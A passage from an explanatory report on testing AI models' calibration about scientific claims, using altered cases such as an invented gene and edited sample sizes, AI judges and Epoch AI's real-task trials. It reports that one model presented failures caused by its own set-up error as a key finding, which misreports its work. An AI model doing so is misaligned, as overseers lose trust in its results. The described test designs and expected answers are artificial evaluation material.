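| Day workers left out | No exact figure | Below 34% |

The day workers are the control group. Without them, the study shows only that NORVEL2 is linked to migraine among night workers, which would also be true if the gene caused migraine in everyone. A good answer would lower the probability and explain why.

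The change between versions is more informative than any one answer. Cutting the sample from 800 people to 200 should reduce the odds to a third of what they were, so a model that gives the basic version 60% should give the smaller study about 33%. A model that does this starts too high but responds correctly to the sample size. A model that gives the same answer every time, whether 5% or 80%, doesn't respond to it at all.

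Remembering what happened to 5-HTTLPR doesn't help a model here. Suppose it recognizes the disguised claim, remembers that it failed, and divides the odds by ten in every version. Its answers for 800 and 200 people become 5% and 1.7% instead of 34% and 15%, but the odds for 200 people are still a third of the odds for 800. If the model relies on its memory so heavily that it ignores the sample size, as Opus ignored the missing PECAM1 data, its score gets worse.

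Models can also revise their estimates too much. In the biological tests by Igoe and colleagues, models read up to 16 experimental results one at a time and gave a new probability after each. They tended to change their probabilities more than the results justified, and the order of the results affected their answers. In the single-cell experiments, models changed their answers too little, but the hypotheses were different. Those in the Igoe tests concerned matters such as the effect of a particular drug on a particular gene in one cell line, so the models probably had few remembered answers that could keep them from updating.

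Leaving a famous case recognisable can also be useful. Rosie Redfield's main objection to the arsenic paper was that the growth medium contained enough phosphate, 3.1 micromoles per litre, to support all the bacteria. A tester could change this figure to 0.03. By her calculation, the phosphate would then support about a million cells per millilitre, far fewer than the 20 to 30 million in the paper. This objection would no longer hold, though the others would. A model that still raises it is probably repeating the published criticism without redoing the calculation.

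### What the edits lose

Editing one number in a paper can make it inconsistent with the others. A study with a quarter as many people has twice the standard error, so it needs an effect twice as large to reach the same p-value. If the tester changes only the sample size, a careful model may lose confidence because it notices the contradiction, not because the sample is small. Huang and colleagues avoided this by recalculating all the supporting statistics, which is much harder for a full paper with many tables and figures.

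The invented gene, NORVEL2, also has no earlier research behind it, whereas readers in 2003 could weigh experiments in mice and monkeys. The tester could invent similar experiments, but a model with a search tool would soon find that neither they nor the gene exist. The test therefore has to run offline. Even then, the model may suspect that the case is artificial and look harder for tricks than it would in ordinary work.

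An invented claim also has no real outcome. The table's probabilities follow from the figures in the text, so they test whether a model reasons correctly from a stated starting point. In real research, choosing that starting point is often the hardest part. A model could score perfectly on NORVEL2 and still be far too trusting of a new paper that gives no failure rate for similar claims.

In the single-cell experiments, AI judges with the original answer key usually scored runs that followed the reversed data lower than runs that ignored it. Telling the judges to check whether the agent's own analysis supported its answer largely corrected this. A tester who alters a case should write a new key for each version.

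### Real research tasks

Research rarely comes with a planted flaw or a list of options. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement.

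One of Astra's mistakes is relevant to caution. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had mistaken a fault in its own set-up for a discovery, much as the arsenic team apparently did with contaminated samples.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested newer models in November, and again none met the standard. The models tested included the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results.

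These results are only indirect evidence about caution, because they also reflect skills such as design and writing, and they come from few tasks. But the pilot experiment would make a good test. A tester could give a model two sets of logs in which 22% of runs fail, one where the output limit cut the answers off and one where the answers are complete but wrong. Only the second set would support a conclusion about the abilities of the models in the logs.
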